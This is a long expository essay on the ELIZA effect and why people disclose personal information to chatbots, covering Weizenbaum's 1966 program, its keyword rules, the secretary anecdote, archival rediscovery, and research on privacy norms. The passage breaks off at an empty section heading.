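# The ELIZA Effect and Personal Disclosure to Chatbots, 1966 to 2026

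## What the ELIZA effect is, and what counts as telling a chatbot too much

The ELIZA effect is the tendency of people to read more understanding into a computer program's words than the program has. It is named after ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it between 1964 and 1966. People who tried ELIZA also told it personal things, a behaviour that has no settled name. Both behaviours are now common among users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is less clear whether reading understanding into a chatbot leads people to tell it personal things.

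Early ELIZA users had a reason to disclose personal details that did not depend on any belief about the program. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) points out that ELIZA's therapist script put the user in the position of the client, and clients talk about their troubles. Popular accounts usually treat the ELIZA effect and personal disclosure as a single story. In the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The ELIZA Effect*, entranced users reveal intimate details of their lives to a program that gives an illusion of empathy. Listeners will naturally conclude that the illusion prompted the revelations, but the evidence for this is thin. In an incident that Berry and Ciston (2024) trace through Weizenbaum's writings, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed. This shows that she wanted privacy from him, but not what she thought ELIZA understood.

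The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the standard definition of the ELIZA effect in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995). As Berry and Ciston quote it, people "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, produced by computers. Hofstadter was mainly criticizing his own colleagues, some of whom wrote that a program had drawn an analogy between heat flow and water flow when it had only matched short lists of tokens that looked like English words. *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017) excerpts his simplest example, a person who thinks a cash machine is grateful because its screen shows "THANK YOU".

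Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with computers at MIT, defined the effect in *Life on the Screen* as a tendency to "treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are". Her definition is broader than Hofstadter's, which describes a mistake in reading, because "treat" covers conduct as well as belief. She also wrote that people need very little interactivity to project their own complexity onto a program. Her later *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007) extended the phrase to people's willingness to talk to computers and their reluctance to talk to one another. Hofstadter's narrower sense is more useful for asking why people confide in programs, because a definition that already includes confiding can't explain it.

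### Five things that come apart

Even Hofstadter did not keep to understanding. In the passage on ELIZA itself, which the course notes *CCM* extract, he wrote that some users thought the program understood them, sympathised with them and even empathised with them. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) goes a step further and uses the term for attributions of consciousness. At least five things need separate names:

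- believing that the partner is human, which is a belief about who or what is producing the words;
- attributing understanding, the judgement that a program grasps what one means;
- attributing feelings or consciousness, the judgement that there is something in the program that can care or suffer;
- responding socially, which means treating a machine by the rules of human contact, for instance by thanking it, whatever one believes about it;
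- disclosing, which means telling it personal information.

Any of these can occur without the others. The belief that a partner is human has effects of its own. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that AI created more closeness than human partners did in emotionally engaging conversations, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. The children Turkle studied in the early 1980s regarded computers as intelligent but attributed emotion only to people.

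*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. One participant, who has muscular dystrophy, gives the assistant "completely unfiltered, zero-judgment everything, because it's a robot", and says that it has no feelings about any of it. With people, such as a paid caregiver, the same participant holds back depending on who they are. So an ordinary user can also disclose fully without believing that the assistant is human or has feelings. But when the assistant suggested getting up for a walk, the participant reacted with "You idiot, you know this stuff about me", which is how one scolds a person and credits the program with at least some knowledge.

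### Self-disclosure and over-disclosure

*Personally speaking* defines self-disclosure as the voluntary act of sharing information about oneself. Between people it is usually reciprocal, and it is one of the main ways they form relationships. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes layers of disclosure that run from peripheral facts to the intimate core of a person, with painful emotions such as fear at the deepest level. A study that simply counts disclosures will not distinguish a user who mentions a screen reader from one who describes a panic attack. Because disclosure is voluntary, it does not include information that a company infers about its users. One blind participant, for example, told Taheri and colleagues that ChatGPT had probably inferred the blindness from uploaded material, without any direct statement.

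Over-disclosure is disclosure that a person would have withheld had they known who could see it or how others could use it. *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure* (Anvari and Wehbe, 2025) puts more weight on relevance, treating details unrelated to the user's original problem as part of over-disclosure. Relevance is easier to judge from a transcript, but it identifies the wrong cases. It can miss a diagnosis that is relevant to a health question but that the user would have withheld had they known who stores it, and it can include a rambling but harmless account of a holiday.

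For example, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Participants took the chatbots' humanlike empathy as a sign of humanlike accountability, and wrongly believed that the rules protecting what a patient tells a licensed therapist, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA, also covered their chats. They over-disclosed if they spoke freely because of that belief.

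Some worrying disclosures are harder to classify. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47% reported discussing health with ChatGPT and 35% their personal finances. People who disclose despite such doubts may be making a trade they would make again, or they may have only a vague idea of what they are trading. The survey cannot distinguish these cases, because over-disclosure depends on what someone would have done with better information, which researchers seldom observe.

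### Information and its setting

Someone who over-discloses is usually mistaken about where the information will go. Contextual integrity is a theory of why that matters. Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which people object to even when it exposes no secrets. On her account, information remains governed by the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives examples of the original theory's two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness concern what people may ask or reveal, so a physician may ask a patient's age but a bank teller may not. Norms of distribution concern who may pass information on, so a friend may be allowed to hear about someone's sexual history but not to repeat it.

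*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019), a later statement of the theory, describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as in confidence or by legal requirement. A flow respects privacy when it follows the legitimate norms of its setting. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) concludes from this that changing even one parameter creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. It also notes that users write about other people, who become subjects of a conversation they took no part in.

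*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a user who mentions a medical fact while asking for health advice, and a system that later draws on it when drafting an email to a colleague. The system had legitimate access to the fact throughout, but it was wrong to move the fact from one setting into another. Chatbots also make it unclear who the recipient is. Taheri and colleagues found that six of their 12 participants disclosed more freely, or with less effort, to an assistant than to people. These six thought of the recipient as the assistant, which does not judge. Three disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that keeps the data. The grouping is the researchers' interpretation of a small sample, but it shows how the same message can be appropriate for one recipient and inappropriate for another.

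Research by Tran and colleagues suggests that ordinary users reason this way only in part. They showed each respondent 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT history, and varied seven features of the sharing. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected how appropriate the sharing seemed. Its purpose had no detectable effect, nor did whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, although the theory suggests that both should matter. A 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, cited by Taheri and colleagues, appears to show that the recipient does matter. For reading sensitive documents, 60% of respondents preferred AI to a person, provided that the tool kept no images and passed none on. Among disabled respondents, only 17% preferred it if a technology company would receive the images. That comparison changes the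 safeguards as well as the recipient, so it does not overturn the experiment. Contextual integrity is more reliable for describing what went wrong with a disclosure than for predicting what users will mind.

It also explains why disclosure is not harmful in itself. Nissenbaum sees "nothing wrong with sharing or gathering information about ourselves and others", and people often benefit from it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) lists relief from stress and anxiety among the benefits that users perceive in confiding, though perceived benefits are weaker evidence than measured ones. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders, some participants had told a chatbot things they did not feel comfortable telling their therapists. Some of them may otherwise have told nobody. Disclosure can also have practical benefits.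 A blind participant in Taheri and colleagues' study tells the assistant that they are blind so that it reads an inaccessible document word for word, but is warier of telling rideshare drivers, some of whom had cancelled when told.

### Rule-based programs, language models and fluency

ELIZA and ChatGPT produce their replies in very different ways. ELIZA was a rule-based program that searched the user's sentence for keywords and used a fixed script to turn them into a follow-up question, so its replies could contain only the user's own words and phrases that a person had written beforehand. Such programs were still in use long after ELIZA. Kwesi and colleagues cite a review in which 92.5% of mental health chatbots relied entirely on decision trees, or branching scripts, for their dialogue. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which has no such script. Developers train an LLM on vast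 amounts of text, from which it learns statistical patterns of language, and then adjust it towards replies that people prefer. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes the system as synthesising text that it predicts will sound natural and meet the user's needs. It composes each reply afresh, and nobody can list in advance everything it might produce.

The most obvious result is fluency, meaning how grammatical, relevant and humanlike a program's text is. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people assume, as a rule of thumb, that any fluent, responsive language has a mind behind it. This rule would have worked well for most of history, because open-ended language of that kind came almost only from people.

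Fluency is easy to confuse with warmth (how caring the text sounds), memory (whether the program carries facts from one conversation into the next) and competence (whether its answers are right). Taheri and colleagues' interviews include a fluent answer that lacked warmth and an assistant that remembered a fact but used it poorly. In the first case, a participant with an anxiety disorder asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs gentle feedback, and it in effect advised them to toughen up. The participant agreed that the answer was on topic and made sense, but found it ableist. In the second, a participant was planning a trip with an assistant that had their wheelchair on record, and it recommended the same wheelchair-taxi company in every answer, whether or not it was relevant.

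More memory does not necessarily lead to more disclosure. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared chatbots with and without memory and found no difference in how much participants said they had disclosed, although they may have revealed more personal details in conversations with the chatbots that had memory. ELIZA and a current chatbot differ in fluency, warmth, memory and competence, so even if people tell the current one more, that alone does not show that fluency is the reason.

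### Two explanations of why people confide

One explanation is that people confide in chatbots because they feel understood. Cooperman's essay *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on Turkle's recent book of the same name, quotes Turkle's view that chatbots "make people feel seen, heard, and even loved". Users can feel understood whether or not they believe the program understands them, much as a film can move people who know that the characters are invented.

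The rival explanation is that people confide because no person is there to judge them. In 2007 Turkle attributed early users' trust in ELIZA to their distrust of the people who would understand them. She also met a 74-year-old man in a Massachusetts nursing home who kept a robot doll in his room and would have preferred to discuss his problems with a robot. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said.

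The explanations predict different results. If people disclose because they feel understood, they should disclose more when the replies are better, and little on a plain on-screen form. If they disclose because no person is there to judge them, they should disclose almost as much on the form as in conversation, and less once they learn that a human is reading, however good the replies are. An experimenter can therefore test the explanations by changing either what the chatbot says or who people think is listening, while keeping the other the same.

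The two are hard to separate in practice. A warm reply may make a user feel understood and also reassure them that no criticism is coming, so an increase in disclosure after warm replies fits both accounts. Not everyone regards a program as incapable of judging, either. The participant with the anxiety disorder uses ChatGPT without an account so that it cannot evaluate them.

The ELIZA effect could well be a cause of disclosure if people confide in chatbots because they feel understood. But if they confide because nobody is judging them, the effect is unnecessary and might even discourage disclosure, since a listener that understands a confession could also disapprove of it.

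## 1964–1967: how ELIZA worked and what its users did

*ELIZA*, Weizenbaum's paper of January 1966, described the program's procedure step by step and printed the therapist script in full. Readers can therefore work out what the program was doing when a user felt understood, whereas with current chatbots they have to guess. The user typed a sentence or two on a typewriter connected to a large computer that many people shared, then pressed the carriage return twice. The typewriter printed the reply in capitals.

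### From a sentence to a reply

ELIZA kept everything specific to a conversation in a script, a separate list of keywords and rules that a writer could edit without changing the program. The therapy material was in a script called DOCTOR. There were also scripts in German and Welsh. The largest vocabulary anyone had tried by 1966 was about 50 keywords.

The program read the user's text from left to right and looked up each word in the script's list of keywords. It also swapped the first and second person, so that "I" became YOU, "my" became YOUR and "am" became ARE. The swap made an echoed sentence sound like an answer, but it ignored grammar. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes getting the original program running again. It answered "your foot itches" with "WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY FOOT ITCHES".

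ELIZA replied to only one phrase or sentence, however much the user typed, and it used commas and full stops to select which one. If the program reached one of these marks before finding a keyword, it discarded everything up to that point. If it had already found a keyword, it discarded everything after the mark.

A phrase could contain several keywords, so each had a rank, and the highest-ranked one determined the reply. Weizenbaum gave the example "I know everybody laughed at me". Without ranks, ELIZA would respond to the first keyword, "I", with something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind, so he ranked that word higher, and ELIZA replied "Who in particular are you thinking of". In DOCTOR, "computer" and "machine" had the highest rank, 50, so a user who mentioned a computer would get a reply such as "DO COMPUTERS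 WORRY YOU", whatever else the phrase contained.

Each keyword had two kinds of rule. A decomposition rule was a pattern that split the user's phrase into numbered parts. The program tried a keyword's patterns in order and used the first one that matched. A reassembly rule was a template for the reply, with a number marking where a part of the user's phrase went. Most patterns had several templates, and the program used each in turn before repeating one. Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear who catches only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days". Wishing to seem interested, the foreigner asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

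When a phrase contained no keyword, DOCTOR could reply with one of four stock remarks that suited almost anything, including "PLEASE GO ON" and "WHAT DOES THAT SUGGEST TO YOU". According to Berry and Ciston, "Please go on" became a running joke at MIT. The program could also return to something the user had said earlier, which made a much stronger impression.

### Two turns of the published dialogue

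The 1966 paper includes a conversation with an unnamed user who starts by complaining that men are all alike. In the fifth message the user types, "It's true. I am unhappy."

"It's true" contains no keyword, so the program discards it at the full stop. "I" and "am" are both keywords of equal rank, and "I" comes first, so the program uses the rules for "I". After the swaps the phrase reads YOU ARE UNHAPPY. The first pattern for "I" requires YOU followed by WANT or NEED, and fails. The second pattern has six parts, and fits:

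| Part | What the pattern requires | What the phrase supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any words, or none | nothing |
| 2 | YOU | YOU |
| 3 | ARE | ARE |
| 4 | any words, or none | nothing |
| 5 | SAD, UNHAPPY, DEPRESSED or SICK | UNHAPPY |
| 6 | any words, or none | nothing |

This pattern has four templates. The program has already used the first to answer the user's previous message, about being depressed, with "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". So it takes the second, puts part 5 at the end and prints "DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY". The program has only moved one place down a list, but a reader sees a therapist who offers sympathy and then asks about the treatment. The same pattern also fits "I am not sad". The word NOT falls into part 4, which none of the templates use, so if the first template is next, the program replies "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SAD".

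The user's last message in the dialogue is "Bullies." The program built its reply from a message the user had sent twelve messages earlier, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The keyword in that message was "my", and the program had echoed the sentence as "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Whenever "my" was the highest-ranked keyword, DOCTOR also made a second reply from the same sentence, using one of four special templates, and stored it in memory without printing it. In this case the template was "DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR", which the program completed with the user's words about the boyfriend.

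"Bullies" is not a keyword, so the program replied with either a stock remark or a stored one. The 1966 paper mentions only that a "certain counting mechanism" had to be in a particular state for it to use a stored remark. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (Shrager, 2021) explains from the original code that this was a counter that ran from 1 to 4 and then started again. The program printed its oldest stored remark only when the counter stood at 4. Under the published rules, the remark about the boyfriend was the oldest in the queue, followed by four about the user's mother and father. At any other count, the user would have received the first stock remark on the list, "I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY".

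So the line that sounds most like insight, in which a therapist connects bullies with a domineering boyfriend, depended on the position of a counter. Weizenbaum pointed out in his second paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), that all the other replies in the dialogue respond only to the message just before them, and that any further continuity is "entirely illusionary". In the replies about the user's parents, for example, the program asks to hear more about the family, asks who else in the family takes care of the user, says "YOUR FATHER", and then asks what else comes to mind about the father. These replies are the four templates of a single rule, used in the order the script lists them, though they look like a patient line of questioning.

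Weizenbaum called the published conversation "typical". *Eliza, Part 1* (2011), an essay on the program's history, says this stretched the truth considerably. It argues that any fairly long session produces a reply that exposes the trick, and that such failures are at least as common as apt replies like those in the published example.

### Why a therapist

DOCTOR imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, an American psychologist whose method encourages patients to keep talking and largely leaves the direction to them. Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one side can pretend to know almost nothing about the world, so he did not have to store facts about it in the program. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking,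 not that he has never heard of boats. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a similar example that Weizenbaum later gave the writer Pamela McCorduck: a psychiatrist who asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco wants to hear what the patient has to say about it.

The script still contained some knowledge of people. Weizenbaum observed that answering "Everybody hates me" by asking for someone in particular relies on a specific hypothesis about the world. A user who found that reply perceptive was partly right, because it reflected Weizenbaum's own understanding of how people talk, which he had supplied before the conversation began.

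ELIZA was a poor imitation of a therapist. Jeff Barnett, who worked at SDC, a research centre that had its own copy of ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled a demonstration for two psychology professors from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The professors laughed and said the program was perfect for showing students how not to do Rogerian therapy.

Instructions also helped new users keep up their side of the conversation. Weizenbaum reported in 1967 that, before first using DOCTOR, people were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and under no circumstances leave the role. He found it remarkable how quickly the replies deteriorated when someone did.

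This instruction limits what the early sessions can show. Someone following it would type troubles that may be invented, and would address the machine as a doctor because the experimenter had asked them to. The published dialogue reads as if the user was doing this. The user mentions being sent by a boyfriend, which is plausible for a visit to a psychiatrist but unlikely for a session at a typewriter in a computer laboratory. DOCTOR's opening line, which asked users to state their problem, also encouraged them to act as patients. The instruction also discouraged messages that would have exposed the program, such as a factual question or a change of subject.

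Acting does not explain everything that Weizenbaum noticed. His 1966 paper mentions that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, which would be a real mistake about the program. He gave no numbers and did not describe what these people had heard beforehand. Anyone who took ELIZA for a human typist would naturally credit it with understanding, so the remark is weak evidence about users who knew that it was a machine.

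### The secretary who asked for the room

The most famous ELIZA user knew it was a program. In the 1967 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and one day asked to try it. She typed a few sentences while he looked on, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He believed this showed that the program had succeeded in maintaining "the illusion of understanding".

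Weizenbaum told the story again in his 1976 book critical of computing, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage quoted by Berry and Ciston. The events are nearly the same, but some details differ. In 1967 he stated as fact that the secretary knew she was talking to a machine, whereas in 1976 he inferred that she "therefore surely knew" because she had watched him for many months. The later account also leaves out her request for permission to use the program, and it reports that she asked him to leave instead of giving her polite question.

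The conclusion has changed much more. In the 1976 version, Weizenbaum uses the story to show how deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer and how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it. He adds that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A delusion requires a false belief, whereas an illusion can persist in someone who knows better, as when a stick in water looks bent to a person who knows it is straight. In both versions the secretary knew what ELIZA was, and Weizenbaum identifies no false belief of hers in either. The 1976 version adds no observation of her that would justify the stronger word "delusional".

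Her request does not even establish the weaker claim. Weizenbaum was her employer, and he was watching her type on a machine that put every word on paper. People writing a diary or a private letter may also want an onlooker to leave, and that doesn't show they think the paper understands them. She may have wanted to write about something personal or about him, or she may have felt foolish playing a patient in front of her boss. Any of these motives would fit the explanation that people confide in machines to avoid being judged.

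Weizenbaum's interpretation has some support. The secretary asked him to leave only after a few exchanges, so something about the conversation may have changed her mind. Perhaps a reply struck her as apt and she wanted to continue in earnest. But DOCTOR's questions about family and feelings could also make a conversation personal without seeming to understand anything, as a questionnaire can. Her words to the program might help settle the matter, but no known transcript records them. The anecdote supports the modest conclusion that someone who knew ELIZA was a program was willing to type things to it that she did not want her employer to read.

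Later versions claim much more. The headline of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* turns a single polite question into a demand by people in general. The article also describes many users confessing problems in their lives and relationships, and a sense of intimacy that persisted after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked. Weizenbaum's two papers of the 1960s report no such confessions. Apart from the dialogue, the only user behaviour they describe in any detail is the secretary's.

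### What the archives have changed

For about fifty years, almost everyone who tried ELIZA was using a copy. The 1966 paper included the DOCTOR script but not the program. According to Lane and colleagues, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the technology company BBN, wrote his own version in the language Lisp from the published description. It spread among universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A short version in BASIC, printed in a hobbyist magazine in 1977, reached owners of home computers and inspired hundreds more versions. Many people believed that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp, although he had used MAD-SLIP, a now obscure language.

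In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, searched Weizenbaum's papers at MIT with the archivist Myles Crowley. The first folder they opened in a box of "computer conversations" contained a printout of the program. Its main part is about 230 lines long and has no comments. Besides the counter, the code contains other features that the 1966 paper leaves out. For example, it treats the word "but" as a break in the sentence, like a comma or a full stop (Berry, Ciston and colleagues, 2025). *Conversations about conversational code* (Marino, Weil and colleagues, 2026) reports further discrepancies between Weizenbaum's published accounts and the code.

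Lane and colleagues got the program running on 21 December 2024, on software that imitates the original computer. They had to write a few missing functions and correct a one-character error, but about 96% of the running code matches the printout exactly. They gave the program the 1966 script, with typing errors corrected, and entered the user's side of the famous dialogue. The replies matched the published ones except in two places. They had to change the user's "I'm depressed" to "I am depressed", because this version lacks a rule for handling the contraction, and the sentence comparing the program to the user's father produced a fragment of code instead of a reply. The printout is evidently not quite the version Weizenbaum described. The program also crashes when someone types a number, as in "you are 999 today".

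The restoration shows that rules like those in the paper produce nearly all of the published replies. It cannot show that anybody typed the user's messages in one sitting, and the archive gives reason to doubt that. Berry and Ciston compared versions of the dialogue from 1965 to 1976 and found that the user's lines differ. In a draft from March 1965, the user says "He's right. I am unhappy" and hopes to get along better with "father". In print, "He's right" became "It's true", and "father" became the user's mother, who does not appear in the draft. The line about needing help originally ended "that much is clear" and later ended "that much seems certain". Weizenbaum edited some of the typescripts by hand.

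Under the 1966 rules, someone could make several of these changes to polish the user's English without affecting ELIZA's replies. "He's right" and "It's true" both come before the first keyword, and "that much is clear" comes after a keyword and a comma, so the program would have discarded all three. The change of parent could have affected a reply, because "my mother" triggers a rule that "father" without "my" does not. In *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, a note on the published conversation concludes that Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed it for the paper, or at least heavily edited a real one. If so, the dialogue is poor evidence of what anyone confided, though it demonstrates the rules well.

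Better evidence may yet come from archived printouts of conversations between ELIZA and real people. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* describes these printouts, which come from experiments that psychiatric researchers at Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital ran in the mid-1960s. They survived among the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and are the only known transcripts of such conversations apart from the published dialogue.

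It has been harder to establish who the users were. Writers often assume that the secretary was the person in the dialogue, whom Weizenbaum called a "user", a "patient" and a "young lady". In his 1976 book, he encourages this mistake by presenting the dialogue and the anecdote about the secretary only a few pages apart, but he never says that they involve the same woman. If the two are treated as one person, the secretary appears to have a depressed mood and an overbearing boyfriend, and her request for privacy looks like the start of a confession.

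Berry and Ciston searched the staff lists of Project MAC, the MIT research programme that housed ELIZA. Their group once considered whether both women might be fictional or composites, but Berry and Ciston think it clear that Weizenbaum's secretary used the program. An informant who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s claimed that the secretary was the original "young lady", but Berry and Ciston could not confirm this. In August 2024 they added that they were now highly certain of the secretary's name and were debating how to acknowledge her.

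### A research platform or a chatbot

In a summary of their book *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026), Berry and colleagues argue that ELIZA was a general platform and DOCTOR was only one demonstration of it. They count at least five major versions between 1965 and 1968 or later. Other scripts included a mathematics tutor, one for psychiatric research, one that dealt with a poem about the Belsen concentration camp, and a parody of Richard Nixon. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used the later versions, whose source code nobody has found.

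The 1967 paper supports this view. By then Weizenbaum had replaced the original with a more powerful program, also called ELIZA, which could do calculations and hold three scripts at once. In one script, by the physicist Edwin Taylor, the program quizzed a student about how to synchronise clocks in New York and San Francisco. According to the 1966 paper, however, the only serious scripts at that time imitated therapists, so the platform's uses became varied only later, although its design was general from the start.

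Shrager makes the bolder claim that Weizenbaum worried about how readily people misinterpret computers and built ELIZA so that researchers could study this. The best evidence is an unpublished outline, signed by Weizenbaum, for experiments on conversations in which people have the impression that the other party understands them, when it has grasped only a fragment of what they typed. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum also asks how one might degrade ELIZA's replies step by step to find the point at which people stop believing they have a human partner. These passages show that he saw the program's scientific use early on, but not that he wrote it for that purpose, and he never carried out the experiments. McCorduck, who had interviewed him, gave a simpler account, in which he had become interested in language and wondered whether simple rules could produce complex-seeming replies.

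DOCTOR kept a conversation going by hiding every failure to understand. Weizenbaum soon came to see this as a fault, and in 1967 he argued that the program should reveal its failures instead. In his example from the newer ELIZA, a user states that a ball has a radius of 10 and asks for its area. The program has formulas for circles and spheres but nothing about balls, so it asks whether it may treat the ball as a circle. When the user says no, it proposes a sphere, and when the user agrees, it prints the answer. A user of that script could hardly overestimate what the program understood, because it stopped to ask whenever something was missing. But DOCTOR was the script that Weizenbaum had published in full, and programmers copied it into the versions of ELIZA that most people came to know.

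## 1967–1976: the first explanations

Weizenbaum's earliest explanation was that programs impress people who don't know how they work. Shrager finds it in a 1962 magazine article about a program that played gomoku, a board game similar to Go. Weizenbaum repeated the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's observation that people tend to call a result intelligent when they cannot follow how it was produced, and that when they learn the method, they feel a little fooled and call it merely mechanical. Weizenbaum suggested, with some sarcasm, measuring an AI programmer's success as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on. The 1966 paper on ELIZA begins with the same idea, and he explained the program's rules in such detail partly so that it would no longer seem magical.

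Ignorance does not fully explain the ELIZA effect, since knowing about the program did not always dispel it. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still asked him to leave the room. A short history of AI from the Open University also describes users who stayed deeply engaged even when they knew how ELIZA worked, though this is a recollection, not a measurement. In 1967 Weizenbaum offered an explanation that does not depend on ignorance.

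### What the speaker supplies

Weizenbaum began his 1967 account with a patient who hears "Tell me about boats" and assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. He pointed out that this assumption, realistic or not, is useful to the patient because it preserves the sense of being heard and understood. Speakers then protect that sense by crediting the other party with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. These attributions come from the speaker and show only in how the speaker interprets the replies.

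As long as the replies fit these assumptions, the speaker's image of the partner stays intact. A reply that is hard to fit may even improve the image, because the speaker thinks of a more complicated reason for it, which makes complicated readings of later replies seem sensible. But if the speaker's excuses for the partner become too large or contradict one another, the image may collapse, and the speaker decides, "He is not, after all, as smart as I thought he was."

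Unlike the 1962 article, this theory predicts that an odd reply will sometimes strengthen the impression of understanding, and that the impression will give way suddenly instead of fading. Weizenbaum meant the theory to cover conversations between people as well. He later told McCorduck that guests at a cocktail party often give a suitable answer to something they have not fully understood, and that this is "not cheating."

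The theory is vaguer about people who know they are typing to a machine. Weizenbaum wrote only that one might speak of a machine's "credibility" instead of its plausibility. This leaves open whether such users believe the program understands or merely enjoy a conversation that reads as if it did.

### Understanding for a purpose

Weizenbaum left open the possibility that programs could understand. He argued that people interpret what they hear through their belief structure, a term he took from the social psychologist Abelson for the beliefs a person brings to a conversation. Because a belief structure is the product of a whole life, and no two lives are the same, nobody understands anyone else completely. Yet people understand one another well enough for what they are trying to do, so he held that understanding is always relative to some purpose. He thought it unfair to require a machine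 to have the same imagery in mind as the speaker, because no human listener could pass that test either.

Weizenbaum then applied this standard to his own work. He wrote that people feel understood when the other party asks relevant questions and finally answers their question or solves their problem. By such criteria, the programs in his paper "understood what they were being told". A few pages earlier, he had described DOCTOR as maintaining an illusion of understanding. The two statements are compatible if DOCTOR fails the test, which it arguably does, since it asked questions that seemed relevant but never solved anything. Weizenbaum himself did not make an exception for DOCTOR.

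The test is also flawed because it relies on a feeling. A user can feel understood by a program that happens to print the right question, whether or not the program understood anything. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* points out that Weizenbaum had used a stricter test in 1966, which was whether a program could draw valid conclusions from what someone told it, rather than whether it could keep a conversation going.

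Weizenbaum's call for programs to reveal their misunderstandings follows from his account of the illusion. If the illusion lasts until the user runs out of excuses for the program, a program can prolong it by never clearly showing that it has failed to understand, as DOCTOR did. He granted that people also hide misunderstandings, often out of politeness, but wrote that "we cannot afford to elevate this occasional tactic to a universal strategy".

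The newer ELIZA asked permission before treating a ball as a sphere, and it also told users when it had not understood them. In one session, a user taught it some German phrases, then asked in German for the square of a number but typed "is" instead of "ist". The program replied that it did not understand. The user apologised, corrected the word and got the answer, 900. In the lesson about synchronising clocks, the program restated the student's plan to use two signals and asked whether it had understood correctly.

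The calculating script was much less able to chat because it reported when it did not understand. Weizenbaum gave the example "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means", which contains five of the script's keywords. DOCTOR could perhaps have produced a remark about it, but the calculating script would have replied that it did not understand. Weizenbaum did not test whether the calculating script's users formed a more accurate idea of the program than DOCTOR's users did, although his theory implies that they should have.

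### The Harvard experiments

Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch were the Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital researchers whose ELIZA printouts survive. In an ordinary conversation, each person adapts to the other, which makes it hard to tell who caused what. ELIZA followed fixed rules, so the researchers could hold one side steady and study the other. *Man-machine natural language exchanges based on selected features of unrestricted input*, the first of their two 1967 papers in the *Journal of Psychiatric Research*, presents the computer as a tool for studying communication between two parties.

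Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce a short exchange from the second paper. A subject reports having been very depressed, and the program asks to hear more about these feelings. The subject explains that the feelings usually start on going to work. The program asks the subject to elaborate, and the subject begins, "Well, it just happens that". The request to elaborate would have suited almost any statement, but the subject treats it as a sensible question about this one. Weizenbaum's theory would lead us to expect this, though a polite subject in an experiment might also keep typing without feeling understood.

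The three researchers complained that ELIZA's plausible conversation "often leads to disputes over the alleged intelligence of the computer", and that these disputes distracted from its use as a simplified model of communication. According to Shrager, though, they were not explicitly studying how people interpret a program. They used Weizenbaum's original program with a slightly different script, called YapYap. When researchers recently ran that script again, it reproduced the conversations in the surviving transcripts exactly, so readers can now trace each reply to the rule that produced it.

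### Random answers from a counsellor

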